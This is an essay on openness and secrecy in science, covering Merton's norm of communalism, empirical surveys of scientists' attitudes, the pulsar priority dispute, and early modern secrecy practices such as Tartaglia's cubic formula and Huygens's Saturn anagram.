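# Scientific openness and scientists' resistance to secrecy

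## What openness and secrecy mean in science, and two accounts of why scientists share

Openness in science means making findings, and whatever others need to check and use them, available to anyone who wants them. Secrecy means withholding some or all of that, temporarily or permanently. Scientists commonly say that results belong to everyone, and journals, citations and prizes for discovery all depend on people publishing. But scientists also hide unfinished work from rivals, sign confidentiality agreements with companies and occasionally withhold a finding because they think it is dangerous. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have long disagreed about why scientists share. Some think scientists do so because they believe it is right, while others think they do so because it benefits them and would stop if it didn't.

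Grigory Perelman and Andrew Wiles both worked privately for years on famous mathematical problems, but they released their proofs differently. Perelman, a Russian geometer, worked alone and showed nobody anything until November 2002, when he posted the first part of a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional spheres, on a public website. No colleague had checked it. *Manifold Destiny* (Nasar and Gruber, 2006) pointed out that if the proof had a hole, another mathematician could fill it and claim the victory. Perelman told Nasar and Gruber he would have been pleased if that had happened. Wiles worked on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years and told almost nobody except his wife. He explained in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that anything to do with Fermat drew too much interest, and that "too many spectators" would have ruined his concentration.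 He had a colleague go through the proof before he announced it in 1993.

### What there is to share or withhold

A scientific result comes in parts, and a researcher can release one and keep another. The most basic part is the fact that the result exists. The others include the method or proof, the data, the physical materials (tissue samples, plasmids, laboratory animals) and the computer code. Machine learning adds the trained model, the file of numbers that a program has learned from data. Anyone who has this file can run the system, but a paper describing the system is not enough to run it. In interviews for *How Do Scientists Define Openness*, biomedical researchers who were asked what openness meant to them insisted on considering data, models, software, papers and materials separately. Many found it easier to define openness by what it isn't, using words like "hiding" and "secrecy".

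People have long had ways to show that a result exists without revealing its content. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, worried constantly that his ideas would be stolen. He left sealed and dated accounts of his discoveries with the Royal Society so that he could later prove when he had made them, as Zuckerman (1988) recounts in *Intellectual Property and Diverse Rights of Ownership in Science*. By 1986 mathematicians had a procedure for announcing a complete proof without revealing its details. Its descendants, called zero-knowledge proofs, convince a checker that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Bischoff describes their current use in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, an article about a quantum computing breakthrough that Google kept secret to prevent misuse.

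Mathematicians have objected to announcements of results without details. After OpenAI made such an announcement in 2026, saying it had many new results, a mathematicians' group asked the profession what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. The resulting recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), rest on old expectations that authors understand their arguments, vouch for them, give talks and answer questions. Merely announcing that a proof exists meets none of these expectations. AGMAI also asked companies to stop trying advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, a request that concerns access to the trained model rather than to the paper.

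Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, notes that scientists comply with the norm of sharing far less for raw data and details of method too small to publish on their own than for publishable results. *“Open science” meets commercial realities* describes some Australian synthetic biologists as "sharing by not sharing", meaning that they satisfy the rules on publication and appear open without really sharing. *How Does One “Open” Science* argues that science has never been fully open or fully closed. A question about whether a laboratory is open therefore needs to specify which part of the work is meant and to whom it is open.

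### Where secrecy comes from

Rivalry is the most familiar source of secrecy in science. Only the first person to publish a discovery gets the credit, so a scientist who shows unfinished work helps competitors and risks being scooped, meaning that a rival publishes the result first. This secrecy usually ends when the paper comes out.

Commercial secrecy can be permanent. Bright and Heesen (2023) write in *To be Scientific is to be Communist* that a company's researchers might keep results secret to stay ahead in a race for a product, to protect a manufacturing process, or to stop news that would make the company look bad. Hiding bad news from customers and regulators is much worse than keeping useful knowledge about a process from competitors.

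Governments restrict the sharing of research through classification, which is legally enforced government secrecy, and through export controls. Many governments presume that research should stay free of both. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* quotes the American policy of 1985, which said the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". But the exceptions can be broad. In 1988, Zuckerman reported that the Reagan administration had recently used export law to make scientists withdraw papers from a meeting.

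Scientists may also withhold results because they fear doing harm. In the pure case, nobody orders them to do so, and they give up the credit. Google said it kept its quantum result quiet to prevent misuse, but this also hid the result from competitors, and we can't tell from the stated reason which mattered more.

These four sources do not cover every case. Researchers who have promised their subjects anonymity withhold data to keep that promise. Wiles, by his own account, kept his work secret because he wanted to be left alone, not because he feared a rival or any harm.

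### Merton's argument of 1942

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known statement of openness as a duty in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He took the goal of science as an institution to be extending certified knowledge, meaning statements of regularities that are confirmed by evidence and logically consistent. In his account, this goal and the methods of science give rise to norms, which are rules about what members of a group must do, must not do, should prefer or may do. Norms draw their authority from the institution's values. Scientists learn them by instruction and example, colleagues punish breaches, and each scientist absorbs them to some degree until they work as a conscience.

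Merton argued that scientists follow the norms of science both because the norms help science advance and because scientists believe they are right. The norms had not been written down as a code, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings on the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague breaks the rules.

He found four norms. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, no matter who makes it. "Communism", now usually called communalism, makes findings common property that scientists must share. Disinterestedness makes scientists answerable to their peers, so that private motives do not decide what they report. Organized skepticism requires them to suspend judgment and test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that church or state would prefer to keep unquestioned.

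Every scientific finding builds on earlier work. Newton acknowledged this in his remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, a phrase that, as Merton noted, was itself inherited and went back at least to the twelfth century. Merton's case for communalism was that findings, as the product of collaboration, form a "common heritage" in which the discoverer's own share is very small. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs ever had a say in who used it. The discoverer keeps only recognition, ideally in rough proportion to what the discovery added. This is why scientists quarrel so bitterly over priority, or who was first, a subject that Merton later returned to.

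Zuckerman pointed out how odd this kind of property is. In ordinary law, ownership is essentially control, so owners may keep a thing, sell it or, within limits, destroy it. But a scientist who keeps a finding secret cannot claim it, and can be sure of the credit only by giving it away.

If findings belong to the community, a scientist who hides one is holding on to something that is no longer his, and Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of the norm. His example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, who left important discoveries unpublished. Merton allowed that Cavendish may simply have been modest. But Aldous Huxley found him "selfish and anti-social", and Merton took those words as a sign that Cavendish had broken a rule, since they would be strange words for a man who was merely shy. One novelist's reaction is weak evidence for a norm among scientists.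 Better evidence appears in a footnote, where the French naturalist Réaumur defends himself against people who thought it strange that he had published trade secrets of steelmaking. He asked whether our discoveries are so completely ours that the public has no right to them. His critics, though, plainly thought that secrets should stay secret, so the passage is also evidence against the norm.

Merton saw that communalism conflicts with treating technology as private property. He cited an American court ruling of 1897 under which someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". He also observed that some scientists had begun patenting their work to make sure the public could use it.

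Merton was writing in wartime to defend science, and he said that attacks on it had forced scientists to ask what they stood for. He drew examples from Germany, writing that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, the method of making ammonia invented by a chemist of Jewish descent. Enebakk (2007), in *The Three Merton Theses*, shows that Merton's first list of norms, published in 1938 with Nazi Germany in mind, had five entries (impersonality, intellectual honesty, integrity, disinterestedness and organized skepticism) and no duty to share. Before he added sharing, Merton had reviewed a book by the British scientist J. D. Bernal, a man of the radical left, who declared that "in its endeavour, science is communism". The word "communism" became awkward in the 1950s, during Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists, when the sociologist Bernard Barber proposed "communality" in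 its place.

Turner (2007), in *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context*, reads Merton's 1942 essay as a liberal argument, in the language of the Left, that science already polices itself closely and needs protection from outside demands. That purpose doesn't make the norm a fiction, but it is a reason for care, and later critics and surveys have tested Merton's list. It may also explain why he didn't discuss military secrecy under communalism, even though he was writing during the war. His examples of withholding there are a reclusive genius and the patent system, and Hiroshima appears only in a footnote he added later.

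### Commitment or interest

Both accounts of why scientists share can cite Merton for support. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more upright than other people. He thought they differ because they work within an institution that controls a wide range of motives. Once a norm is in force, it is in a scientist's interest to obey it, because a breach brings punishment from colleagues and, for anyone who has absorbed the norm, a bad conscience. Merton wrote that conscience and expediency "largely coincide". When they do, nobody can tell from a scientist's behaviour which of them motivates it.

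According to the commitment account, scientists share because they believe openness is right, and they will do so even when it disadvantages them. According to the interest account, they share because it benefits them, and they stop when it doesn't. Heesen develops the second view. Credit for discoveries advances a scientist's career, and published steps towards a larger discovery earn credit too. If each step earns enough credit for its difficulty, people who care only about credit will publish as they go, without any contract, enforcement or altruism. Heesen claims only that real scientists respond to credit somewhat, and that this is enough to keep the habit of sharing alive. The philosopher Michael Strevens disagrees. He argues that credit rewards scientists for publishing after a discovery but for hoarding their work before it, so they need something like a social contract to make them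 share early.

The two accounts lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a company offers to fund a laboratory on condition that the company approves every paper. Scientists committed to openness will refuse the money or fight the clause, and those who sign will feel that they have given something up. Scientists who share out of self-interest will sign once the money is worth more to them than the lost papers, feel little need to apologise, and go back to publishing if the company leaves.

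A change of employer should be a sharper test, because the person stays the same. After moving from a university to a company, a scientist committed to openness would keep trying to publish and would take lower pay for a job that allows it, while one who shares for credit would stop once promotion no longer depended on papers. But papers also help their authors get other jobs, so even a scientist with no commitment to openness might accept somewhat lower pay for the right to publish.

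Scientists' decisions about sharing are hardest to interpret when they think a result is dangerous. Merton made no exception for danger: he wrote that science condemns the suppression of a discovery even where the motive is innocent. Still, a scientist can sincerely believe in openness but believe more strongly in not getting people killed, and will then withhold a dangerous result and lose the credit for it. On the interest account, scientists withhold a result when publishing it would bring blame or cost them their funding, and they publish even a dangerous result when a rival is about to. What a scientist stood to lose is therefore more informative than whether the result was published.

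### Sharing while others share

Scientists may also hold the norm sincerely but follow it only as long as others do. This fits the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which Heesen uses. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to them and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, and may punish them if they don't. Heesen gives the example of sharing food, which many people might stop doing if nobody expected it of them. Driving on the right is different, because anyone who sees everyone else driving on the right will do the same, whatever others expect.

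Strevens compares sharing research to sharing food. Heesen thinks it is often more like driving, because credit makes sharing worthwhile even without a social contract. He suggests testing this by looking at who complains loudest when somebody withholds a result. If direct competitors do, they are probably objecting to a broken contract, because in his model they gain from a rival's secrecy. The model predicts that secrecy hurts people working on neighbouring problems.

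If sharing is conditional in this way, it can collapse even when pay, employers and dangers stay the same. A few conspicuous defectors are enough to change what everyone else expects, and people who still believe in openness will then start hiding their work. Perelman's history partly fits this account. As a young man he was drawn to Richard Hamilton, the mathematician whose method he later completed, because Hamilton freely told him things years before publishing them. In 1996 Perelman sent Hamilton a long letter setting out an idea, hoping to work together. He got no answer and decided to work alone. "If everyone is honest, it is natural to share ideas," he told Nasar and Gruber. But six years after the letter he made his proof public, including to mathematicians he did not trust, which looks more like commitment than conditional sharing.

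AI has given mathematicians a new reason to wonder how others will behave. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes how anyone can paste a published open problem into an AI system and return an hour or two later for an answer. Writing lists of good problems for others to work on has long been one of the more generous things a mathematician can do. Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, now calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field". His essay is one mathematician's warning and does not show that anyone has stopped publishing problems.

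## Do scientists believe in sharing, and do they do it?

Merton described the duty to share without interviewing a sample of working researchers. In 1969 Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, began interviewing a sample he had picked from scientists with theories about the Moon. They were under unusual pressure because the Apollo missions were bringing back rocks that could prove them wrong.

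### The moon scientists and the case for secrecy

Mitroff interviewed a little over forty scientists four times each over about three years, between Apollo 11 and Apollo 16. His article, *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), gives the number as forty-two and places them among the most prestigious people who studied the lunar rocks. The American Institute of Physics' guide to his tapes and transcripts, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), gives the number as forty-three, including the Nobel laureate Harold Urey.

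In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff explains that he wanted to find out which Moon scientists would hold on to a pet theory whatever the rocks showed; secrecy was not his main subject. Their colleagues kept naming the same three people, and also judged those three to be the programme's outstanding scientists. Almost everyone he interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. Several defended bias outright, arguing that nobody struggles through years of difficult work, and the bureaucracy of a Moon mission, for an idea they don't care about.

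From remarks like these, Mitroff concluded that each of Merton's norms has a counter-norm, a rival rule that scientists also use to justify what they do. He called the counter-norm to communalism "solitariness". Penn State's *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) reproduces his table, in which discoverers have a right to control what happens to their discoveries and secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act". The idea of paired rules was consistent with Merton's own suggestion that institutions tend to be built around conflicting norms.

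Mitroff also argued that secrecy helps science to advance, for three reasons that Michael Mulkay summarises in *Norms and ideology in science* (1976). Researchers who keep quiet avoid disruptive quarrels over priority. A scientist whose rivals try to steal a result learns that the work matters and is encouraged to continue. And a scientist who hides a finding can take the time to check it without losing the credit to somebody faster.

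The last of these is the most convincing, though it depends on the rule that only the first to publish gets the credit. If scientists shared credit with whoever confirmed a result, they could check it in public. The argument about theft is odd, because rivals can only try to steal what they have already heard about. Secrecy may prevent quarrels over priority, but it can also start quarrels, as radio astronomers at Cambridge found out in 1968.

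Mitroff argued that science needs secrecy as well as openness, and commitment as well as detachment. His interviews show that respected scientists say this, which is evidence against the view that Merton's list of norms is complete. They can't show that science would do worse with less secrecy, since he had no example of a more open science to compare. Mitroff granted that many of the reasons he heard in favour of bias might be "nothing more than outright rationalizations", but he thought that even rationalizations reveal the rules people work by. His interviewees were also eminent scientists who were competing, so one would expect them to defend secrecy especially strongly.

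### Mulkay and the pulsar dispute

Mulkay, a sociologist at the University of York, accepted Mitroff's evidence but drew a more sceptical conclusion. Scientists could appeal to a rule in favour of sharing or to an equally respectable rule in favour of secrecy, so he saw no reason to think that either governed them. He called the rules "vocabularies of justification", stock phrases that people choose to suit their interests at the time.

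His best example is the discovery of pulsars, stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. When the Cambridge group published the first paper on them in 1968, competing groups accused it of secrecy. They said that Cambridge had delayed publication, had printed too little data for others to follow up, and should have told colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. The Cambridge astronomers replied that they had needed time to check, and that they were entitled to interpret their own observations first and to protect a research student's first achievement. They added that the press might have misrepresented the discovery, and that an important result ought to benefit the reputation and funding of the group that made it. Some also denied any undue delay. Whether astronomers argued for sharing or for ownership thus depended on whether they had the data, and Cambridge got its way because it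 controlled the information.

Mulkay then asked whether scientists reward one another for sharing. By his definition, a community has institutionalised a norm only when it regularly rewards people for conforming to it. But scientists give recognition for published results that they find useful, and research papers are written so impersonally that readers learn almost nothing about how the authors behaved. Readers who did know would still have reason to use a secretive group's good result, because ignoring it would hold back their own work. Six years after the pulsar quarrel, two members of the Cambridge group received a Nobel Prize, partly for the discovery.

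Mulkay argued that the public came to think of scientists as open-minded and selfless because scientific leaders chose flattering vocabulary when they addressed outsiders, a habit that the sociologist Thomas Gieryn later called boundary-work. Mulkay drew on histories of American science. In the 1920s the physicist Robert Millikan campaigned to convince the American public that scientists were modest, honest, altruistic and reverent. After the Second World War, scientists persuaded politicians that the values of science made outside supervision unnecessary. They obtained huge amounts of government money and largely wrote the rules for spending it.

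This argument is stronger against some norms than others. The virtues in Mulkay's historical examples are mostly objectivity, impartiality, disinterestedness and good character, and do not include sharing results. He shows that scientists used an idealised picture of themselves to win money and independence, but not that they promised openness to do it. Scientists did argue about openness in the pulsar dispute, but they were arguing with each other.

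### A norm that people often break

Followers of Merton argue that evidence of secrecy does not disprove a norm of openness, just as honesty is still a norm even though people lie every day. Liars show the norm's force when they conceal their lies, make excuses when caught, and resent being lied to. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman wrote that norms are "not behavior" but standards by which people judge behaviour, a remark that Bray and von Storch (2014) quote in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* to support their own survey. Merton had made the same point about scientists who let national loyalty distort their judgment. Their colleagues condemned them, and "in the process of condemning their violation, the mores are reaffirmed".

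The pulsar dispute fits this reading quite well. The rivals were indignant, and the Cambridge astronomers felt they owed an explanation. Those who denied any delay conceded even more, because they would have had no reason to deny a delay that needed no excuse.

But if every breach of a norm counts as a sign of its strength, no amount of secrecy could ever count against it. A test of communalism has to consider separately whether scientists endorse the norm, follow it, and enforce it. They endorse it if they think researchers ought to share, follow it if they do share, and enforce it if they penalize withholding, for instance by complaining, refusing to collaborate, or denying credit. Scientists endorse, follow, and enforce the norm of honesty reasonably well. Mulkay's case against communalism mostly concerns enforcement, since the Cambridge group's secrecy drew complaints but its work later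 won a Nobel Prize.

### What American scientists told Melissa Anderson

In their survey *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries measured what scientists endorse separately from what they do. They analysed answers from 3,247 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Some were in mid-career and had just won their first large research grant, and the others had recently held postdoctoral training grants. About half of those approached replied.

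*What Is Ethical Research?* (Christensen, Freese and Miguel, 2019) describes a survey that asked respondents about six pairs of statements, each a norm and its counter-norm. In the pair on sharing, the norm was that scientists openly share findings with colleagues, and the counter-norm was that they "protect their newest findings for priority in publishing, patenting, or applications". Three other pairs covered Merton's remaining norms, and the other two covered self-government by scientists and judging work by quality instead of quantity. Respondents rated how far each statement should represent scientists' behaviour, how far it represented their own behaviour, and how far it represented scientists' typical behaviour, on a scale from "very little or not at all" to "to a great extent".

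Anderson's team added up each person's answers across the six pairs to see whether they leaned towards the norms, the counter-norms, or neither. About 90 per cent leaned towards the norms when describing how scientists should behave, and another 7 or 8 per cent were evenly divided. When describing their own behaviour, 60 to 70 per cent leaned towards the norms, with a slightly higher share among mid-career scientists. Only 5 to 10 per cent did so when describing other scientists, while 60 to 75 per cent thought their colleagues followed the counter-norms more than the norms.

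Academics reported more adherence to the norms than researchers at for-profit companies. Scientists who called their field competitive reported less adherence than those who called it cooperative.

These totals combine six norms, so they do not show what share of scientists think their colleagues withhold results. Some of the counter-norm statements are also hard to disagree with. One was that scientists compete with others in their field for funding and recognition, which respondents could agree with without accusing anyone of misconduct. The figure for colleagues therefore probably overstates secrecy.

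Anderson and colleagues examined each norm separately in a 2010 analysis, which Bray and von Storch summarise. Respondents again supported the counter-norms much less than the norms. There were few clear differences between disciplines, but among early-career respondents, those in physics, mathematics and engineering supported communalism the most.

### Reading the gap

Scientists in these surveys endorse the norms and say they follow them fairly well themselves, but say other scientists follow them badly. These ratings can't all be accurate, because each respondent is also someone else's colleague.

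Christensen and colleagues put more trust in what scientists say about others than in what they say about themselves. Two of them are development economists, and researchers in that field who study bribery ask a firm's owner what similar firms pay, because he won't admit to his own bribes. There is also direct evidence that scientists overrate themselves. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Swedish researchers read the national research council's rules of good practice, including one on accounting openly for methods and results. They then rated themselves as better than others in their field at following such rules, and their field as better than other fields.

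Yet scientists also underestimate how much their colleagues share. In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, respondents estimated what percentage of their discipline posts data or code online, and in every discipline the estimate was lower than the share of respondents who said they had ever done so. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure is self-reported and counts people who may have posted only once. Still, a claim to have posted a file online is easier to check than a claim to be "open", so lying about it is riskier.

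Christensen and colleagues mention an innocent explanation that applies to sharing in particular. Many researchers keep a project quiet while they are working on it and share everything once it is published. They may honestly describe themselves as open, thinking of their published work, and their colleagues as secretive, thinking of the projects those colleagues won't discuss. Two scientists who behave identically could then each report that they follow the norm and the other doesn't.

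The gap is therefore better evidence of what scientists expect of one another than of how much they withhold. Those expectations matter if scientists share only while they believe that others do. Anderson's team warned that people who see a mismatch between ideals and conduct may start to behave as their peers do, especially if they fear a competitive disadvantage. Researchers who wrongly think that their colleagues are secretive could become secretive themselves.

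The same asymmetry appears when scientists explain why people share. Researchers surveyed for *Beliefs about social dynamics and open science*, a 2025 study, mostly attributed their own sharing to cooperation and the public good, and other people's to requirements or prestige. They had volunteered for a survey about open science, so they were probably keener on it than most. Their answers can't settle whether scientists share out of commitment or self-interest, but they are a reason to distrust any scientist's testimony on the matter, favourable or not.

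### Sharing what, and when

Scientists support sharing less strongly when the work is unpublished. Bray and von Storch asked climate scientists, who seldom have patents to protect, six questions about sharing and received 286 usable replies, a response rate of about 7 per cent. Respondents strongly agreed that results should be public property, that hiding important information from other scientists is unacceptable, and that others should have access to their data after the first publication. But their answers ranged across the whole scale on whether scientists have a right to keep initial findings secret to secure full credit. In a British survey that Bray and von Storch cite, 21 per cent of natural scientists agreed that they were secretive about work in progress.

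Newer surveys still find support for the ideal, though it looks less overwhelming than in Anderson's. A 2024 study, *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, found that a small majority of respondents thought researchers should always or usually act in ways that express communalism. The difference may not reflect a decline since 2007, because Anderson's team counted anyone who leaned towards the norms over the counter-norms, which is an easier test to pass. Hillmert (2021), in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, sees social scientists increasingly accepting Merton's principles as the standard to which they should be held, without fully living up to them.

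One recent result suggests that belief in sharing is more than a vague wish to sound respectable. *Why researchers cut corners* (2026) used five statements for each of Merton's norms, asked how often scientists should act in each way, and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. Communalism emerged as a distinct attitude, as did universalism and organized skepticism, but disinterestedness did not. Like most of the other studies, however, this one measured only beliefs about how scientists should behave.

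### Sharing at a cost

Even a perfect count of every dataset that researchers posted and every request that they answered would show only how many scientists follow the norm of sharing, not why. Scientists usually give up little by sharing data after publication, because they already have the credit and people who use the data will cite the paper. We would therefore expect them to share whether they are committed to the norm or acting in their own interest.

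Evidence that scientists are committed to sharing has to come from cases in which they knew they would lose something by it, such as priority, a grant or a higher salary, and were free to refuse. Telling a rival about an unfinished result would qualify, as would sending data to a critic who hopes to overturn the finding. A researcher who posts data because a funder insists on it reveals little about his own beliefs. Counts of refused requests from rivals are useful, but a refusal shows only that a scientist's commitment to openness was weaker than the reasons for keeping quiet. A scientist who won't give up a career-making discovery might still share when less is at stake, such as a month's lead.

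The climate scientists largely agreed about sharing when they had little to lose by it, and were divided when it could lose them the credit. The interest account predicts this pattern, but people who sincerely believe in sharing would give the same answers if they also thought a discoverer was entitled to finish the work first, as the Cambridge astronomers said they did.

Enforcing openness can also require sacrifice, and the same test applies to it. The astronomers who complained about Cambridge would have gained from earlier access to the pulsar data, so their indignation is weak evidence that they objected on principle. A complaint from someone with no use for the data would be better evidence, and so would a scientist's decision to do without a useful result because its owners had behaved badly. Mulkay thought that self-interest would stop scientists from giving up useful results in this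 way.

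## How patronage in early modern Europe helped to make science public

In *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, the economist Paul David (2001) traced scientific openness to patronage, the support that rulers and wealthy people gave to scholars in return for service and prestige. Merton thought that the duty to share grew out of the goal and methods of science. David doubted that the methods could explain it, because scholars had studied nature for centuries without feeling any such duty, and company laboratories now use much the same methods as universities but keep their results to themselves.

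### Guarded knowledge

Medieval writers commonly held that the "vulgar multitude" should not have knowledge that gave power over material things. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics' *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, the thirteenth-century Franciscan Roger Bacon hid dangerous findings, including a recipe for gunpowder, in anagrams. Craftsmen kept their recipes secret, sometimes because their guild required it, and merchants did the same with new trade routes.

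Alchemists kept hiding their work into the eighteenth century. *Situating ciphers among alchemical techniques of secrecy* argues that their secrecy was partly a performance. A recipe could seem valuable simply because somebody was hiding it. Vermeir and Margócsy point out in *States of Secrecy* (2012) that alchemists who traded secrets were often disappointed by what they got in return.

Mathematicians had professional reasons to keep their methods secret. Sometime between 1505 and 1515, Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, found out how to solve certain cubic equations, which contain the cube of the unknown number. He never published the method. As MacTutor's *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations* explains, a lecturer's salary and reappointment depended on public contests in which two scholars set each other problems, so a method that nobody else had gave a lecturer an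 advantage.

Del Ferro's pupil Antonio Maria Fior used the rule in a 1535 contest against Niccolò Tartaglia, a largely self-taught teacher of arithmetic in Venice. Each man set the other thirty problems, and all of Fior's were of the one type he knew how to solve, x³ + px = q. Tartaglia found the rule for himself eight days before the deadline. By his own account he then solved all thirty problems in two hours, while Fior solved none of his.

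The rule for solving x³ + px = q is to find two numbers whose difference is q and whose product is the cube of p/3, then subtract the cube root of the smaller from the cube root of the larger. For x³ + 6x = 20, the two numbers must differ by 20 and multiply to 8, so they are about 20.392 and 0.392. Their cube roots are about 2.732 and 0.732, which gives x = 2, and 8 + 12 = 20. Anyone who knew the rule could win the contest, and a clever mathematician might work it out from a solved example. So Tartaglia refused to send his solutions to Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, who asked for the rule through a bookseller in January 1539.

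Cardano offered either to publish the rule under Tartaglia's name or to keep it secret, but Tartaglia replied that he would publish it in a book of his own. In March, Tartaglia visited Milan, relented, and gave Cardano the rule in the form of a poem. According to Tartaglia's account, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, Cardano first swore on the Gospels never to publish the rule, and to write it down only in cipher so that nobody could read it after his death. Tartaglia published this account in 1546, after they had fallen out, so the Mathematical Association of America treats the promise as a fact and the oath as Tartaglia's claim.

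In 1543 Cardano saw del Ferro's notebooks in Bologna and learned that Tartaglia had not been the first to find the rule. According to Quanta Magazine, he decided that this released him from his promise of secrecy, and he published the rule in his *Ars Magna* in 1545. He credited del Ferro as its first discoverer and Tartaglia as its second. He also went well beyond them by solving all thirteen forms of cubic equation that mathematicians then distinguished.

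Apart from breaking his promise, Cardano behaved rather well by the standards of a modern journal. Tartaglia was still furious. He had kept the rule secret partly because he could solve only three of the thirteen forms and wanted to solve the rest. Credit in Cardano's book did not make up for losing sole possession of the rule, because Tartaglia's profession rewarded him for knowing what others didn't, and being credited would not help him win contests.

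### Claiming a discovery without revealing it

Keeping quiet was also risky, because somebody else might make the same discovery and announce it. Seventeenth-century scholars used anagrams to guard against this. The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens had worked out that a ring caused Saturn's odd shape, which had puzzled observers since Galileo. In March 1656, at the end of a pamphlet about Saturn's moon, he printed 62 letters in alphabetical order, beginning with seven a's and five c's. In 1659 he published the solution, "Annulo cingitur, tenui, plano, nusquam cohaerente, ad eclipticam inclinato", meaning that a thin flat ring surrounds the planet, touches it nowhere and is tilted to the ecliptic, the plane of the Earth's orbit.

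Anyone could count the letters in the sentence and compare them with the ones Huygens had printed three years earlier. If a rival had announced the ring in 1657, Huygens could have proved he already knew of it. Until he gave the solution, readers knew little more than that he had found something.

But an anagram's letters can spell more than one sentence. In 1610 Galileo sent out an anagram about Saturn, which he took to be three bodies close together. Johannes Kepler, who served the emperor in Prague and already suspected that Mars had two moons, rearranged the letters into a Latin verse about them. In 1668 the English mathematician John Wallis proposed an international standard for such ciphers, so that nobody could read a different meaning into them. Huygens had suggested a limit of sixty letters, though his own anagram about Saturn was longer.

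An anagram could also let its author claim a discovery he had not finished making. On 5 December 1610 Galileo's friend Benedetto Castelli wrote to him that, if Copernicus was right about the planets, a telescope should show Venus going through phases like the Moon's. On 11 December Galileo sent an anagram to Giuliano de' Medici, and on 1 January he revealed that it announced the phases of Venus. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) raises the suspicion that Galileo took the idea from Castelli. His defenders reply that he later described accurately how Venus had looked over the two months before the letter, which he could not have invented. Mario Biagioli points out in *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012) that if a rival had announced the phases before Galileo had finished observing, Galileo could have solved his anagram and taken the credit for work he had not yet done.

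Sealed notes, like the ones Boyle left with the Royal Society, avoided the problem of ambiguous letters. The Society started using them in February 1668, and the Académie des sciences in Paris adopted them too. They worked only if the scholar trusted the academy. Biagioli compares a sealed note to an insurance policy that its owner hoped never to use. In 1860 the Paris academy gave itself the right to open unclaimed notes after a hundred years, but many in its archive are still sealed.

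Scholars who used these devices usually still expected to publish, and they knew they would lose their claim if they waited too long. Del Ferro had left no such claim, nor any expectation that he would publish.

### What rulers wanted from scholars

David's explanation of the change starts with rulers' reasons for supporting scholars. Some were practical, as rulers wanted help with ballistics, maps, machinery and land drainage. Others concerned display, which David calls the "ornamental" motive. Keeping famous poets, painters and astronomers made a prince look magnificent, which supported his claim to rule.

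Practical patrons often had reason to want secrecy, because some inventions are most useful when nobody else has them, but a prince could gain glory from a discovery only if other people heard about it. In 1610 Galileo named the moons of Jupiter the "Medicean stars" after the family of Cosimo de' Medici, Grand Duke of Tuscany. He also urged Cosimo to give good telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons. Even Galileo's anagrams brought the Medici some publicity, since foreign courts learned from them that the family's astronomer had found something new. *Deciphering Galileo* (Marcus and Findlen, 2019) describes his ciphers as a diplomatic way of revealing what he saw.

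Rulers then had to tell a good astronomer from a fraud. They could form some opinion of a portrait or a poem, but by the late sixteenth century the study of nature relied increasingly on mathematics that few of them could follow. Supporting a charlatan would embarrass a prince, and supporting a heretic would get him into more serious trouble. David argues that patrons therefore mostly stopped trying to judge the work themselves and relied on a scholar's reputation among other scholars.

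Those other scholars could judge only what they had seen, so anyone who wanted a place at court had to show his work to people who might be competing for the same place. He wrote to them, published, gave demonstrations, accepted public challenges and sought election to learned societies. Disclosing his work built the reputation that patrons paid for. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have thought that secrecy was wrong.

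The weakest step in David's argument is the one from expert judgement to disclosure. David counts mathematical contests among the new open practices, but in the contest of 1535 Tartaglia publicly showed that he was better than Fior without revealing his method. He kept the rule secret for years afterwards, and his reputation grew. Galileo, by contrast, could not convince anyone that Jupiter had moons without saying where to look, and then anyone with a good enough telescope could see them. David's argument therefore explains the publication of observations and theorems better than the publication of techniques.

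### One scholar, several patrons

David also used the economic concept of "common agency", in which one person works for several employers with different aims, to explain why scholars got good terms from people much more powerful than they were. Most patrons paid too little, and too unreliably, for a scholar to depend on just one, who might die, fall from power or lose interest. Scholars therefore courted several patrons, and each patron knew that his money might help the scholar to please somebody else. This gave patrons little reason to offer large rewards for exclusive service and encouraged scholars to become known as widely as possible.

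A scholar did better when one patron's gain was another's loss. If he invented a better way to drain marshes, every landowner could use it, so each would be happy to let a neighbour pay for the work. But only one court could have the most famous astronomer in Europe, and a discovery that glorified the Medici did nothing for a rival family. Patrons who wanted fame had to outbid one another, which left the scholar with more of the value of what he knew, either as money or as freedom to choose his own problems.

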